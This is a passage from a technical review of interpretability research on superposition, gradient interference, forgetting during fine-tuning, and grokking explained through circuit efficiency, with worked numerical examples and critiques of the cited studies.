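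The result also allows failures on a negligible fraction of inputs, and those failures might matter. The interference is random only because the designer picks the weights at random. Once the weights are fixed, a given combination of features produces the same errors every time. If that combination came up often, the errors would be systematic.

If language models correct errors in this way, small changes to their activations should have little effect on their outputs (a plateau), while larger changes should have a disproportionately large effect. Hänni and colleagues cite an experiment that found plateaus around activation vectors in GPT-2 small, which they call weak evidence for error correction. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer perturbation experiments as evidence of error correction for specific features in large language models. A plateau could also have a simpler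 cause, such as inactive neurons that stay inactive after a small change.

### Counting the functions a network can compute

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, looked for a lower limit on the size of the network. Suppose a network must compute n pairwise ANDs and output them in a specified order. The order matters because later layers read each result along a particular direction. There are n! possible orders, and each needs different weights. If the weights take up B bits in total, they have at most 2^B different settings, so a single architecture can cover every order only if

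B ≥ log₂(n!)

which grows in proportion to n log n. For a million ANDs, this is about 18.5 million bits.

Adler and Shavit turn this into a width by assuming a fixed number of layers, each with an m × m weight matrix, and a fixed number of bits per weight. B is then proportional to m², so m must grow at least as fast as √(n log n). The number of features a network can compute in this sense therefore grows more slowly than the square of its width. Storing n features takes much less width, proportional only to log n when the number of active features is fixed.

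By the same count, the 4.7 million weights of an MLP layer in GPT-2 small, at 16 bits each, could specify at most about 3.7 million arbitrary ANDs in order. The true number is presumably much lower, since training is unlikely to use every bit.

The limit on bits still holds if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is below half. The inputs here are those in which only the two features of a requested AND are active. Shi and colleagues point out that this choice matters, because if the test used every possible pair of active features and only a few pairs had a requested AND, a network that always output zero would nearly always be right. The limit on bits is weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter. The limit on width also depends on the assumed depth and precision, because a network with more layers or more bits per weight could be narrower.

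This limit applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every function in the family, depending on how its weights are set. A particular function may need fewer neurons. For example, the design of Hänni and colleagues computes all d(d − 1)/2 pairwise ANDs with fewer than √n neurons when d is large enough. This is consistent with the limit because "all pairs, in a standard order" is one fixed function with a short description. Similarly, a short program can print the first million digits of π, although a random million-digit number takes about a million digits to write down. A language model's circuits probably compute both regular and arbitrary functions. Grammar is fairly regular, while people's birthplaces are largely arbitrary, so the limit should constrain factual knowledge more than grammar.

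Adler and Shavit also designed a network that almost reaches the limit. It needs a width proportional to √n log n and a fixed number of layers, and it computes the ANDs without error when at most two inputs are active. Its main technique gives each output a random set of neurons, called an output channel. Both inputs to an AND connect to that output's channel, where a bias of −1 keeps the neurons inactive unless both inputs are active. An input that feeds many outputs would connect to too many channels, which would often overlap by chance with other inputs' channels. The network therefore uses other methods for inputs that feed more than n^(1/4) outputs (about 32 when n is a million), including one that gives each input its own reusable set of neurons, as in the design of Hänni and colleagues.

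With k active features, the width of the exact design grows by a factor proportional to k2^k log d, so ten active features would require 1,280 times as many neurons as two. A language model that represents dozens of features at once would have to tolerate errors or use a different design.

A similar count applies to whole circuits. Bushnaq and Mendel's *Circuits in Superposition* (2024) considers how to compress many small neural networks into one larger network. If each small network has width w and its own neurons, a network of width m can hold m/w of them. But a layer of the large network has m² weights and a layer of a small one has w², so at equal depth and precision, the number of weights would allow up to about m²/w² small networks. For small networks of width 10 in a large one of width 1,000, this raises the limit from 100 to 10,000. The large network could approach that limit only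 if few of the small networks were active at a time and the interference between them stayed small from layer to layer.

### Shared computation in trained networks

Hand-built weights show what a network can express, but gradient descent might never find them. Some evidence suggests that it finds similar ones. Adler and Shavit report that in later work with Dan Alistarh, output channels emerged in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. These were two-layer MLPs trained on sparse formulas made of pairwise ANDs. Shi and colleagues explain that the researchers identified the channels from the signs of the weights, which show a pattern of connections but not how much of the network's performance depends on it.

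Training doesn't always produce the designs theorists expect. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studied a small network trained to compute every pairwise AND and found dense circuits, unlike the sparse random connections in Hänni and colleagues' design.

The most closely examined case started as a test for an interpretability method. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute 100 functions, ReLU(x₁) to ReLU(x₁₀₀). Each input was usually zero and otherwise took a random value between −1 and 1. A simple solution gives one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignores the other 50. An ignored input produces an average squared error of 1/6 when active, so the average over all 100 inputs is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error, and Braun and colleagues took this as a sign that it computed more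 functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to a side effect of the architecture. The network first placed the inputs along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, using a fixed matrix E. The MLP added its results to the stream, and the transpose of E converted the stream back into 100 outputs. The target was ReLU(x) + x, and the stream was supposed to supply the x. But the random directions overlapped slightly, typically by about 0.03, so the stream supplied EᵀEx instead. The MLP therefore had to produce

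ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EᵀE

The matrix M mixes a little of every other input into each target. Bhagat and colleagues tested whether this mixing explained the low loss. The network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs when they set M to zero, but it did again with a random M. The loss fell as they increased the typical size of M's entries from zero to about 0.03, and rose again beyond that.

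Mixing might still have helped only by guiding training towards a good solution that would work without it. To check, Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with mixing and trained it further on targets without mixing. Its loss immediately returned to that of the simple solution. The neurons' input and output directions also lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace where M has positive eigenvalues.

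These controls are strong evidence that the original result depended on mixing, although the full mechanism is still unknown. A solution that Bhagat and colleagues built directly from M beat the simple one, but not by as much as the trained network did. Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs without error bars. The 0.083 baseline is also exact only without mixing, and Bhagat and colleagues didn't adjust it for the mixed targets.

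Bhagat and colleagues found that networks could also beat the baseline without superposition. When inputs were active more than about 20% of the time, networks trained without mixing still computed only half the functions. They lowered the loss by using signals from the features they did compute to add a rough constant to the other outputs. Researchers therefore need to examine a network's mechanism as well as its loss to tell whether it computes extra functions.

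### Changing the loss exponent

Removing the mixing wasn't enough to make the network use the same neurons for several functions. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs, each active 2% of the time, to output exactly ReLU(x) for each input x. The network computed only half the functions when trained to minimise squared error, but computed all 100 about equally well when trained to minimise the average fourth power of the error. Heimersheim was also an author of both earlier papers.

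The ratio of the errors' standard deviation across features to their mean measures how evenly the errors were spread. If half the features had no error and the others had equal errors, this ratio would be 1. It was 0.999 under squared error. For exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, it was between 0.028 and 0.046, and varied by at most 0.003 across random seeds.

Higher exponents favour sharing because they penalise large errors more. Suppose a network can make either an error of 1 on one output or an error of 0.1 on each of 100 outputs. The squared errors add up to 1 in both cases. The fourth powers add up to 1 in the first case and only 0.01 in the second.

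A similar tie occurs in the network. Its outputs are linear in the 50 neuron activations, so the rank limit from the toy model without a ReLU also applies on inputs with a single positive feature. On these inputs, sharing can't give a lower total squared error than computing 50 functions and dropping the other 50. Inputs with several active features could favour either solution. Still, the tie suggests that squared error did little to favour sharing, which is a limit of the training objective rather than of what gradient descent can reach.

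The toy model of superposition does learn to share dimensions among features under squared error, because the ReLU on its outputs removes negative interference. Adding output ReLUs here would defeat the purpose, since those 100 ReLUs could compute the functions by themselves.

Under the fourth-power loss, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, a set that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call its codeword. Each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords. A feature's input weights were about 0.34 for the neurons in its codeword and about −0.02 for the rest. The output weights were close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights. A pseudoinverse is the closest equivalent of an inverse for a matrix that has none.

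To test this account, they moved the activations produced by one feature onto the neurons of another feature's codeword. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the largest output then switched to the second feature. They also rebuilt the network from its codewords using only three numbers: one input weight for neurons in the codeword, another for those outside it, and an overall scale for the output weights. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with 28 times for the solution that drops half the functions and 56 times for a random network.

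The particular choice of neurons hardly mattered. Codewords that the researchers designed reached 1.12 times the trained network's loss when the overlaps between them were small and even, and 1.67 to 1.90 times when they were not. Gradient descent found a better shared solution than any the researchers designed.

Shared neurons still let an active feature leak into other outputs, and the network limited this leakage by making all its outputs too small. For a single positive input, the correct output averaged only 0.81 of its target value. The large advantages over other solutions also apply only to the fourth-power loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also plot each feature's squared error, but only for samples in which that feature was positive, which leaves out leakage into inactive outputs.

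Neurons that belonged to more codewords had smaller input weights. This accounted for about two thirds of the variation in those weights, and the researchers don't fully understand the rest. They also trained a network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons. Its errors were spread fairly evenly, with a ratio of 0.06, but they didn't check whether it used the same kind of code. They report that Gibson, working independently, found binary codes in a similar network trained to identify which inputs were active. Gibson had earlier hand-designed a network that runs one of many small circuits at a time without error.

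It is unclear which of these losses is the better guide to language models. If a language model is well calibrated, small errors in its logits raise the average loss roughly in proportion to their square, while very large errors raise it roughly in proportion to their size. This suggests that its loss would penalise large errors less heavily than the fourth-power loss does. However, a transformer's many later layers can remove small errors before they reach the logits, so sharing might help even without a higher exponent.

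### Readable features that a network may not use

A linear probe might detect the AND of two features in a trained model even if training never produced a circuit for it. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND linearly readable, as long as few inputs are active.

To see why, suppose each neuron's weights for a and b are drawn from a standard normal distribution and there is no bias. The probe adds the outputs of neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the rest. If only a is active, both groups have an average output of about 0.40, so the difference is close to zero. If a and b are both active, the same-sign neurons average about 0.80 and the opposite-sign neurons about 0.33, because opposite weights partly cancel before the ReLU. Rescaling the difference gives the AND. With 2,000 neurons, the typical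 error when only a is active would be about 0.07.

This may explain why probes can read the XOR of arbitrary pairs of features in language models, an observation that Hänni and colleagues cite. The XOR of features a and b is true when exactly one of them is present. It equals a + b − 2(a AND b), so a linear probe can read it once the AND is available. A model seems unlikely to have a use for every such combination.

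Random ANDs could still make learning easier. If a later layer needed one of them, gradient descent would only have to learn how to read it, since neurons would already be computing it. Hänni and colleagues therefore argue that real networks may well compute ANDs in superposition. But their probe relies on knowing the weights, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a later layer would learn the right reading direction from a limited number of examples.

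Researchers could compare the probe's accuracy with that of a probe trained on a random layer of the same width, given the same inputs. Higher accuracy in the trained model would suggest that training had strengthened the AND. To test whether the model uses the AND, they would also need to intervene in a way that changes the probe's reading of the AND but not its readings of the two original features.

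## Competition between features during training

Gradient descent takes small steps, each computed from a few examples, rather than comparing finished solutions. When features share weights, a step that changes one also affects the others. These side effects can determine which arrangement of features a network ends up with and how long it takes to get there.

### How a step for one example affects another

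Gradient interference is the change in one behaviour caused by a training step taken for another. It is easiest to calculate for a linear readout, which has weights r and produces the output r·a from an activation a. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to this output. The gradient with respect to r is then ga, so a step with learning rate η changes r by −ηga. This changes the output on a by −ηg(a·a), and the output on any other activation b by

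−ηg(a·b)

If a and b both have length one and their overlap is 0.1, b gets a tenth of the change that a gets.

Whether this helps depends on the error at b. If g′ is the slope of the loss on b, a small step for a changes that loss by about −ηgg′(a·b). The loss on b falls if a·b is positive and both outputs were too low. This is useful generalisation, as when a model learning to connect "January" with "snow" also connects "February" with it. If one output was too low and the other too high, a positive a·b raises the loss on b. In a whole network, the corresponding change is −η times the dot product of the two examples' loss gradients over all the weights.

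Harmful interference sometimes only delays learning. Suppose a and b have an overlap of 0.1, the output should be 1 on a and 0 on b, and training alternates between them, fully correcting the current example at each step. Starting from r = 0, the first step raises the output on a to 1 and the output on b to 0.1. The second step returns the output on b to 0 but lowers the output on a to 0.99. Each round multiplies the remaining error by the square of the overlap, so training gets within 1% after one round when the overlap is 0.1 but needs 22 rounds when it is 0.9. If there are more independent targets than dimensions, the steps keep undoing one another, and training can only fit the targets approximately.

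Training steps for other features disturb rare features the most, because many of them occur between a rare feature's own steps. Suppose N steps for other features point in random directions in a 768-dimensional stream, and each is as large as one of the rare feature's own steps. Together they change the rare feature's output by about √(N/768) times as much as one of its own steps does. For a feature that appears once in 10,000 steps, that is 3.6 times as much. The real effect should be smaller, since errors on common features shrink early in training.

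### Plateaus and sudden drops

The feature directions also move during training. Take the toy model of superposition with zero biases and only one feature active at a time. If the features are equally common and important, each step moves the direction w_i in proportion to

(1 − |w_i|²) w_i − Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(w_i·w_j) w_j

The first term lengthens w_i until it has length one. The second term pushes w_i away from every feature that has a positive overlap with it.

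Suppose two features in a plane already have length one and are at right angles, while a third has length 0.01. If the third points away from both, nothing repels it and it quickly grows to full length. If it points midway between them, their repulsion almost cancels its growth, so it stays tiny while the other two slowly turn away from it. This delay lasts about 30 times as long as the growth in the first case. The loss barely changes for most of that time and then drops suddenly. Training reaches zero error from both starting points.

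Elhage and colleagues saw sudden drops in loss in toy models with many features. In one network, whose features all ended up in opposite pairs, individual features jumped between distinct levels of capacity (each feature's share of a dimension). The loss dropped at the same moments, slightly at the first jump and more at the second. The researchers suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps like these.

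They also trained a network to store six features in three dimensions. The features came in two groups of three, and those in the same group were active together. Training went through distinct stages, each with a simple geometric change. The network first found a linear solution and later a better nonlinear one. Training tended strongly toward an octahedron in which features from different groups pointed in opposite directions, though it could get there by several routes.

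Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, worked out the possible stages of training for six features in two dimensions when exactly one feature is active at a time. They proved that several regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient is zero. Gradient descent slows down near these points, which produces plateaus in the loss.

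| Arrangement | Features represented | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Square, with a constant output for one of the other two features | 4 | 0.104 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.069 |
| Pentagon, with a constant output for the sixth feature | 5 | 0.062 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 0.048 |

The square's loss follows from the setup. Ignoring the sixth feature accounts for 0.056 of the plain pentagon's loss, while sharing two dimensions among the other five accounts for only 0.013. The constant output reduces the loss slightly because it equals the sixth feature's average value.

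The longest sequence that Chen and colleagues report started from a square with one corner switched off and then passed through the first three arrangements in the table. As the loss fell, the estimated local learning coefficient rose. This coefficient measures complexity and, at the simpler critical points, equals half the number of independent directions in which changing the weights raises the loss. It is 7 for the plain pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon. The lower-loss polygons also need longer feature vectors, with lengths of 1 for the square, 1.17 for the pentagon and 1.32 for the hexagon.

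None of the observed transitions went from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the hexagon's loss is 22% lower than the best pentagon's. Chen and colleagues also sampled weights from the Bayesian posterior, which ranks weight settings by their fit to the data and their prior plausibility. The posterior switched from pentagons to hexagons at 600 to 700 examples. Gradient descent had 1,000, so it was limited by what it could reach in 4,500 to 5,000 passes through the data, not by a shortage of data. But the runs started near squares or from posterior samples for only 100 examples, so they don't show how often training from ordinary random weights gets stuck.

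Chen and colleagues conjecture that every transition in training has a counterpart in the posterior as the amount of data grows. They don't claim that every transition in the posterior has a counterpart in training. The posterior's switch from pentagon to hexagon never appeared in their training runs, but they note that gradient descent may make this switch with a low probability at each step.

### Neurons that features share by accident

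Features can also share a neuron when the network has enough capacity to separate them. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity and attribute it to initialisation and regularisation. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) summarises their result as showing that the initial weights can place a neuron near several concepts.

Regularisation can make this accident permanent. Suppose a feature starts with small weights on many neurons, and training penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. Reducing the reconstruction error makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all of them by the same amount. The smallest weights reach zero first, and the neuron with the largest starting weight ends up representing the whole feature.

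With 100 features, 1,000 neurons and random starting weights, about five pairs of features would share a neuron (100 × 99/2 possible pairs, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000). If their weights on that neuron have the same sign, the features interfere and training tends to separate them. If the signs are opposite, a ReLU on the output removes the interference whenever only one feature is active. Moving one of them to an empty neuron would first require splitting it between two neurons, which raises the sum of absolute weights by up to 41% at a fixed total squared weight. Small training steps may never get past that barrier.

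Training doesn't reach the solution that gives the two features separate neurons, although the network could express it. If the features sometimes occur together, that solution also scores better on the training objective, because separation removes their interference. Ordinary weight decay wouldn't create the same barrier, since splitting a feature between neurons can leave the sum of squared weights unchanged.

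Accidental sharing should become less common as layers get wider. In this simple model, it should also involve different pairs of features in each training run, so comparing several copies of a network might reveal it. But Elhage and colleagues found that correlations between features strongly influence which ones share dimensions, so sharing caused by a shortage of space need not be random.

It is hard to tell how much of the sharing in language models is accidental. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* compared the 30% of neurons in GPT-2 that were most active for positive film reviews with the 30% most active for negative ones, and found that the two groups had more than 60% of their neurons in common. Some of these shared neurons may respond to what all film reviews have in common, and the overlap doesn't show whether the others are shared because of a shortage of space or because of the starting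 weights.

### When shared weights speed up learning

Gradient interference can help a network learn features that it would otherwise learn only after others. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 1,024 features, some much more common than others. Feature i was active with probability proportional to i^(−a), and the network had to multiply the feature's value by i^(−b).

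Without a bottleneck, each feature has its own weight, which approaches its target at a rate proportional to the feature's frequency. The network therefore learns common features first. By time t it has learned roughly the first t^(1/a) features, and most of the remaining loss comes from the rest. Adding up their contributions gives a loss proportional to

t^(−α), where α = (a + 2b − 1)/a

For a = 1.1 and b = 0, α is about 0.09, so halving the loss takes about 2,000 times as many steps as the network has already taken.

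The compressed networks passed all the features through at most 512 dimensions. A fixed random matrix set the feature directions, and training adjusted only the output biases and a square matrix inside the bottleneck. In the middle of training, α was close to 1 for all the frequencies and importances tested, so halving the loss took only twice as many steps. At one point in training, the uncompressed network had learned about 400 features and barely started on the others, while the compressed network was learning all 1,024 in parallel.

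Chen and colleagues attribute this to the random directions, which mix common and rare features. Each training step for a common feature changes the shared matrix, so it also affects rare features. This probably helps because the task is similar for every feature, namely to multiply its value by a positive number. If features needed unrelated outputs, the mixing could slow learning.

The acceleration depends on b, even though the compressed network's exponent stays near 1. When b is 0.5, the highest value they tested, the formula gives α = 1 even without compression. For larger b, the uncompressed network would have the higher exponent. The bottleneck is also not the only difference between the two networks, because the compressed one has a ReLU and biases that the other lacks, and the exponent of 1 appears only with them. The advantage is temporary, because the compressed network eventually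 runs out of capacity and its loss levels off. Chen and colleagues don't know why the exponent settles near 1. The feature directions in their model are also fixed, so they can't rearrange as the polygons do.

### Gradient superposition and model shape

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, study what they call gradient superposition, which concerns how a network's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. Gradient interference instead concerns how a training step on one example affects another. They average JᵀJ over examples, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and define F as the square root of the sum of the squared entries of that average. F is large if the network responds strongly to its inputs or if its responses to different inputs overlap.

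They first trained a toy model with 1,000 features and two dimensions on between 3 and 40,000 examples. As they added examples, F and the test loss rose and fell together, both peaking at 500 examples. In linear regression with noisy data, such a pattern can arise because fitting noise can require large weights, which increase both the prediction error and the sensitivity to the input. The toy model's targets contain no noise, so this explanation is only an analogy.

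Sun and colleagues then trained small transformers in 152 combinations of size and shape, with 0.3 million to 50 million parameters. Deeper networks had narrower residual streams to keep the parameter count fixed. At each size from 10 million parameters up, the shapes with lower loss also had lower F, with correlations of at least 0.95. At 1 million and 1.6 million, the correlations were slightly negative. A shape's effect on superposition might explain the relationship, but Sun and colleagues did not test this by varying interference separately.

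They also caution that F does not count features. A network that copies 100 features separately has F = 10, but so does one that copies a single feature and makes it 3.2 times as large. In their toy model with 40,000 training examples, F had fallen well below its peak, but the network's loss of 0.9932 was slightly worse than the 0.9924 achieved by always predicting the average, for which F = 0. A falling F can therefore mean that a network responds less to its inputs without having learned additional useful features.

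### Fine-tuning in an occupied space

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. New learning has to use directions that already carry other features. Suppose fine-tuning raises one token's logit by 8 on a new activation a. If an old activation b has the same length as a and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with it, that token's logit rises by 0.8 on b. If the correct token's logit on b was less than 0.8 above that token's, the model now gives the wrong answer.

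One remedy is to restrict training steps to directions at right angles to the old activations. But Chen, Zhu and Wang point out in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) that the protected directions eventually fill the space. In GPT-2 small, 768 linearly independent activations would fill it, and any change to a linear readout would then alter its output on at least one of them.

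Another remedy is to mix general examples into the fine-tuning data, but these can easily miss rare features. If a feature is active in one example per million, the mix needs about 4.6 million general examples for a 99% chance of including it at least once.

Chen, Zhu and Wang propose that fine-tuning damages old abilities by merging features. Suppose features a and b rarely occur together in general text, and pretraining has stored them almost at right angles. If nearly every fine-tuning example contains both, the model can save space by storing only their shared direction, (a + b)/√2. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues merged correlated features in this way when dimensions were scarce. After such a merge, a text that contains only a would produce (a + b)/2, which represents a at half strength and wrongly includes b. This can raise the logits of wrong tokens.

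The theory connects these features to weights by making the idealised assumption that a layer's weights can be rewritten as a longer list of virtual rows, each of which controls exactly one feature. Fine-tuning can't adjust these rows independently, because changing one real weight usually affects many features. The theory also treats rows at right angles to each other as belonging to features at right angles to each other, but at most m rows can all be at right angles to each other in m dimensions. The assumption makes the equations easier to work with by removing much of the sharing that causes interference.

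Chen, Zhu and Wang used the theory to design AEGIS, a loss that penalises changes in the correct token's lead over its competitors on a set of general examples. They tested it on 14 fine-tuning tasks with models from three families. Their baseline was ordinary fine-tuning that also included the general examples. When they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, AEGIS raised accuracy from 37.5% to 41.8%. Average accuracy on 44 general benchmarks rose from 39.1% to 42.9%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gains were smaller, from 71.4% to 73.9% on GSM8K and from 66.8% to 68.3% on the general benchmarks. AEGIS needed about 27% more computation when measured on Qwen2.5 models. They ran five random seeds but report only that the variance was below 0.03, which makes small differences hard to judge.

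After Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on GSM8K, a wrong token newly overtook the correct one on the general benchmarks in 2.32 million cases with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.55 million with AEGIS. This suggests that AEGIS's penalty works as intended. These counts measure outputs, not feature directions, so they don't show that features had merged.

The counts are also weak evidence of forgetting, because for every method and all three tasks examined, wrong tokens fell back behind the correct one more often than they newly overtook it. The totals don't add up either. The original model had 18.57 million cases in which a wrong token was ahead. Ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K added 2.32 million and removed 5.75 million, which should leave 15.14 million, but the paper reports 4.37 million.

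### Other explanations for forgetting

Chen, Zhu and Wang contrast their theory with the more common view that fine-tuning shifts a model's output distribution towards the new task and away from old ones. They object that this view doesn't explain how conflicts arise inside the model. The two views are compatible, since merged features could cause the shift.

Gradient interference could also cause the shift without merging any features. In the example where an old logit rose by 0.8, only the readout changed and every feature kept its direction. The old circuits may also remain intact but go unused, for instance because the model now answers every prompt in the format of the new task. Weight decay is probably too slow to explain much forgetting. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, it would shrink an unused weight by 1% over 10,000 steps.

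Researchers could distinguish these explanations by comparing the model's features before and after fine-tuning. If features merge, those that occur together in the fine-tuning data should overlap more, and a probe for one should begin to respond to the other. If the damage comes from gradient interference in the readout, the feature directions could stay the same, and errors should concentrate where old activations overlap with new ones and the correct token had only a small lead. If the model has only stopped using its old circuits, a different prompt or a few training examples might restore the lost ability.

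## Parameter norm and circuit efficiency

Circuits compete for parameter norm as well as for dimensions. If two circuits produce the same outputs but one needs smaller weights, training with weight decay can lower its objective by shifting to that circuit. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) used this idea in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* to explain grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training examples.

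In the standard example, a small transformer learns to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and researchers test it on the rest. It soon answers every training pair correctly but almost none of the others. Thousands of training steps later, its test accuracy climbs to 100%.

### Two circuits that fit the same data

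The explanation assumes that two kinds of circuit fit the training pairs. A memorising circuit stores the answer to each pair and doesn't help with new ones, while a general circuit computes the sum. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how the general circuit does this, and Varma and colleagues summarise the steps.

The network turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. The attention and MLP layers combine the sines and cosines for a and b using identities such as

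cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

which give the sine and cosine of the summed angle. The unembedding then gives each possible answer c the logit

Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Angles repeat after a full turn, just as addition modulo 113 wraps around at 113, so every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer. One value of k would not be enough, because with k = 1 alone the correct answer would score 1 and the two answers next to it would score 0.998. Adding k = 30 raises the correct answer's score to 2 and lowers theirs to 0.90.

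Nobody has described the memorising circuit in similar detail. Varma and colleagues measure it as the part of the logits that the cosine patterns don't explain. They expect this method to overestimate the general circuit and underestimate the memorising one.

### Why the more efficient circuit wins

Training minimises

(1/D) Σ log(1 + Σ_{y′≠y} e^(o_y′ − o_y)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

where D is the number of training examples, o_y is the logit of the correct answer and o_y′ is the logit of a wrong one. Once the network answers every training pair correctly, multiplying all its logits by the same number greater than 1 always lowers the first term. For example, if the correct logit is 10 above each of the 112 others, the loss is about 0.005. Doubling the lead to 20 cuts the loss to about 0.0000002.

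Larger logits usually need larger weights, which increase the second term, the weight penalty. Circuit efficiency is how large a circuit's correct-answer logits are for a given parameter norm. Strengthening a more efficient circuit lowers the first term more for the same increase in the second, so that circuit should be stronger where the two terms balance.

To calculate how much stronger, Varma and colleagues borrow a property of simple networks. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. Multiplying the output by w therefore takes weights that are w^(1/κ) times as large. If a circuit has norm P at strength 1, its norm at strength w is

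w^(1/κ) P

Suppose the general circuit has strength w_G and the memorising circuit has strength w_M. On the training pairs their logits simply add up, so the first term of the objective depends only on w_G + w_M. The penalty is

(λ/2)(w_G^(2/κ) P_G² + w_M^(2/κ) P_M²)

Suppose κ = 1 and the memorising circuit needs twice the norm, so P_M = 2P_G. For a total strength of 1, the best split minimises w_G² + 4w_M², which gives w_G = 4/5 and w_M = 1/5. The general circuit therefore supplies four fifths of the logit. The minimum sum is 0.8, compared with 1 for the general circuit alone and 4 for the memorising circuit alone. The mixture has the lowest sum because a circuit's first bit of strength adds almost nothing to it. On a new pair, the memorising circuit may promote a wrong answer, but with only a quarter of the strength that the general circuit gives the correct one.

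For κ below 2, a circuit's optimal strength is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). At κ = 1.5, the same twofold difference in norm gives a strength ratio of 64 to 1. When κ is 2 or more, the more efficient circuit gets all the strength, because each added unit of strength no longer increases the norm penalty by more than the previous unit did.

This calculation adds the squared norms of the two circuits as if they shared no weights. Varma and colleagues list interference between circuits and limited capacity in bottleneck activations among the constraints their theory leaves out.

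Efficiency explains the delay only if the general circuit is also slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked in a simulation that these premises together produce grokking. They modelled each circuit as a fixed lookup table with a trainable strength, which was the product of two numbers. The gradient for each number is proportional to the other, so they slowed the general circuit's learning by starting its numbers at 0 and 0.005, compared with 0 and 1 for the memorising circuit.

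With κ = 1.2 and P_M = 2P_G, the general circuit began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500. It then replaced most of the memorising circuit, and the test loss fell. When Varma and colleagues made the general circuit less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both circuits started from the same values, the test loss fell along with the training loss. The simulation shows that the premises are sufficient, but it assumes the slow learning seen in real networks. Varma and colleagues leave open what causes that slow learning.

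### The critical dataset size

A new training pair costs the general circuit nothing, because the circuit already gives the right answer. The memorising circuit needs extra norm to store it. As the dataset grows, P_M should therefore rise while P_G stays the same. The critical dataset size, D_crit, is the size at which the two circuits are equally efficient:

P_M(D_crit) = P_G

For smaller datasets, memorising is cheaper and the network should not grok.

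How P_M grows with the dataset is unknown, but a simple assumption shows what could follow. If each stored pair adds the same amount s² to the squared norm, then P_M² = s²D and D_crit = P_G²/s². With κ = 1, the general circuit's share of the logit is

D / (D + D_crit)

This share is one half at the critical size and four fifths at four times that size. With κ of 2 or more, it jumps from nothing to everything at D_crit. The strength of weight decay, λ, cancels out in both cases, so changing it should affect how long grokking takes but not the critical size. (The cost per pair may not be constant in practice, for instance if a network stores its memorised examples in superposition.)

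### Tests on modular addition

Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on one-layer transformers with a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained with AdamW on the whole training set at every step, usually with a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 1.

In one randomly chosen run, the network answered every training pair correctly by step 200, when its parameter norm was at its peak. By step 1,500, the norm had fallen and the general circuit's logit had overtaken the memorising circuit's. The test loss began to fall at step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. The test loss kept falling after step 4,000, even though the memorising circuit's logit for the correct answer was already near zero. Varma and colleagues attribute this to what Nanda and colleagues call clean-up, in which training removes the memorising circuit's remaining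 contributions to wrong answers. Between steps 200 and 1,500, both circuits' logits rose while the total norm fell, so training also made the circuits more efficient. The simple model doesn't include this effect because it keeps P_G and P_M fixed.

To measure efficiency directly, the researchers trained networks that could use only one of the circuits. Networks trained on random answers had to memorise. To isolate the general circuit, they trained networks on large datasets and kept those in which the cosine patterns made up more than 95% of the logits' norm. As predicted, memorising networks needed more parameter norm to produce logits of a given size when the dataset was larger, and general ones did not. The results varied a lot between random seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks could be more efficient than the general ones. Random answers may also exaggerate how much parameter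 norm memorising needs. In real addition, a + b equals b + a, so a network can store one answer for both orders, which it can't do when each order has its own random answer.

The next prediction was ungrokking, in which a network that generalises goes back to memorising. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs and then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to almost zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The drop occurred at nearly the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay. They found similar drops in nine other tasks, and in most of them weight decay again did not affect where the drop occurred.

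Ungrokking is strong evidence that the objective, and not just the difficulty of finding the general circuit, determines which circuit a network ends up with. These networks already had the general circuit, yet further training without new examples removed it. The same experiments also show that gradient descent can miss solutions with lower training loss. On small datasets, networks that started with the general circuit always ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights.

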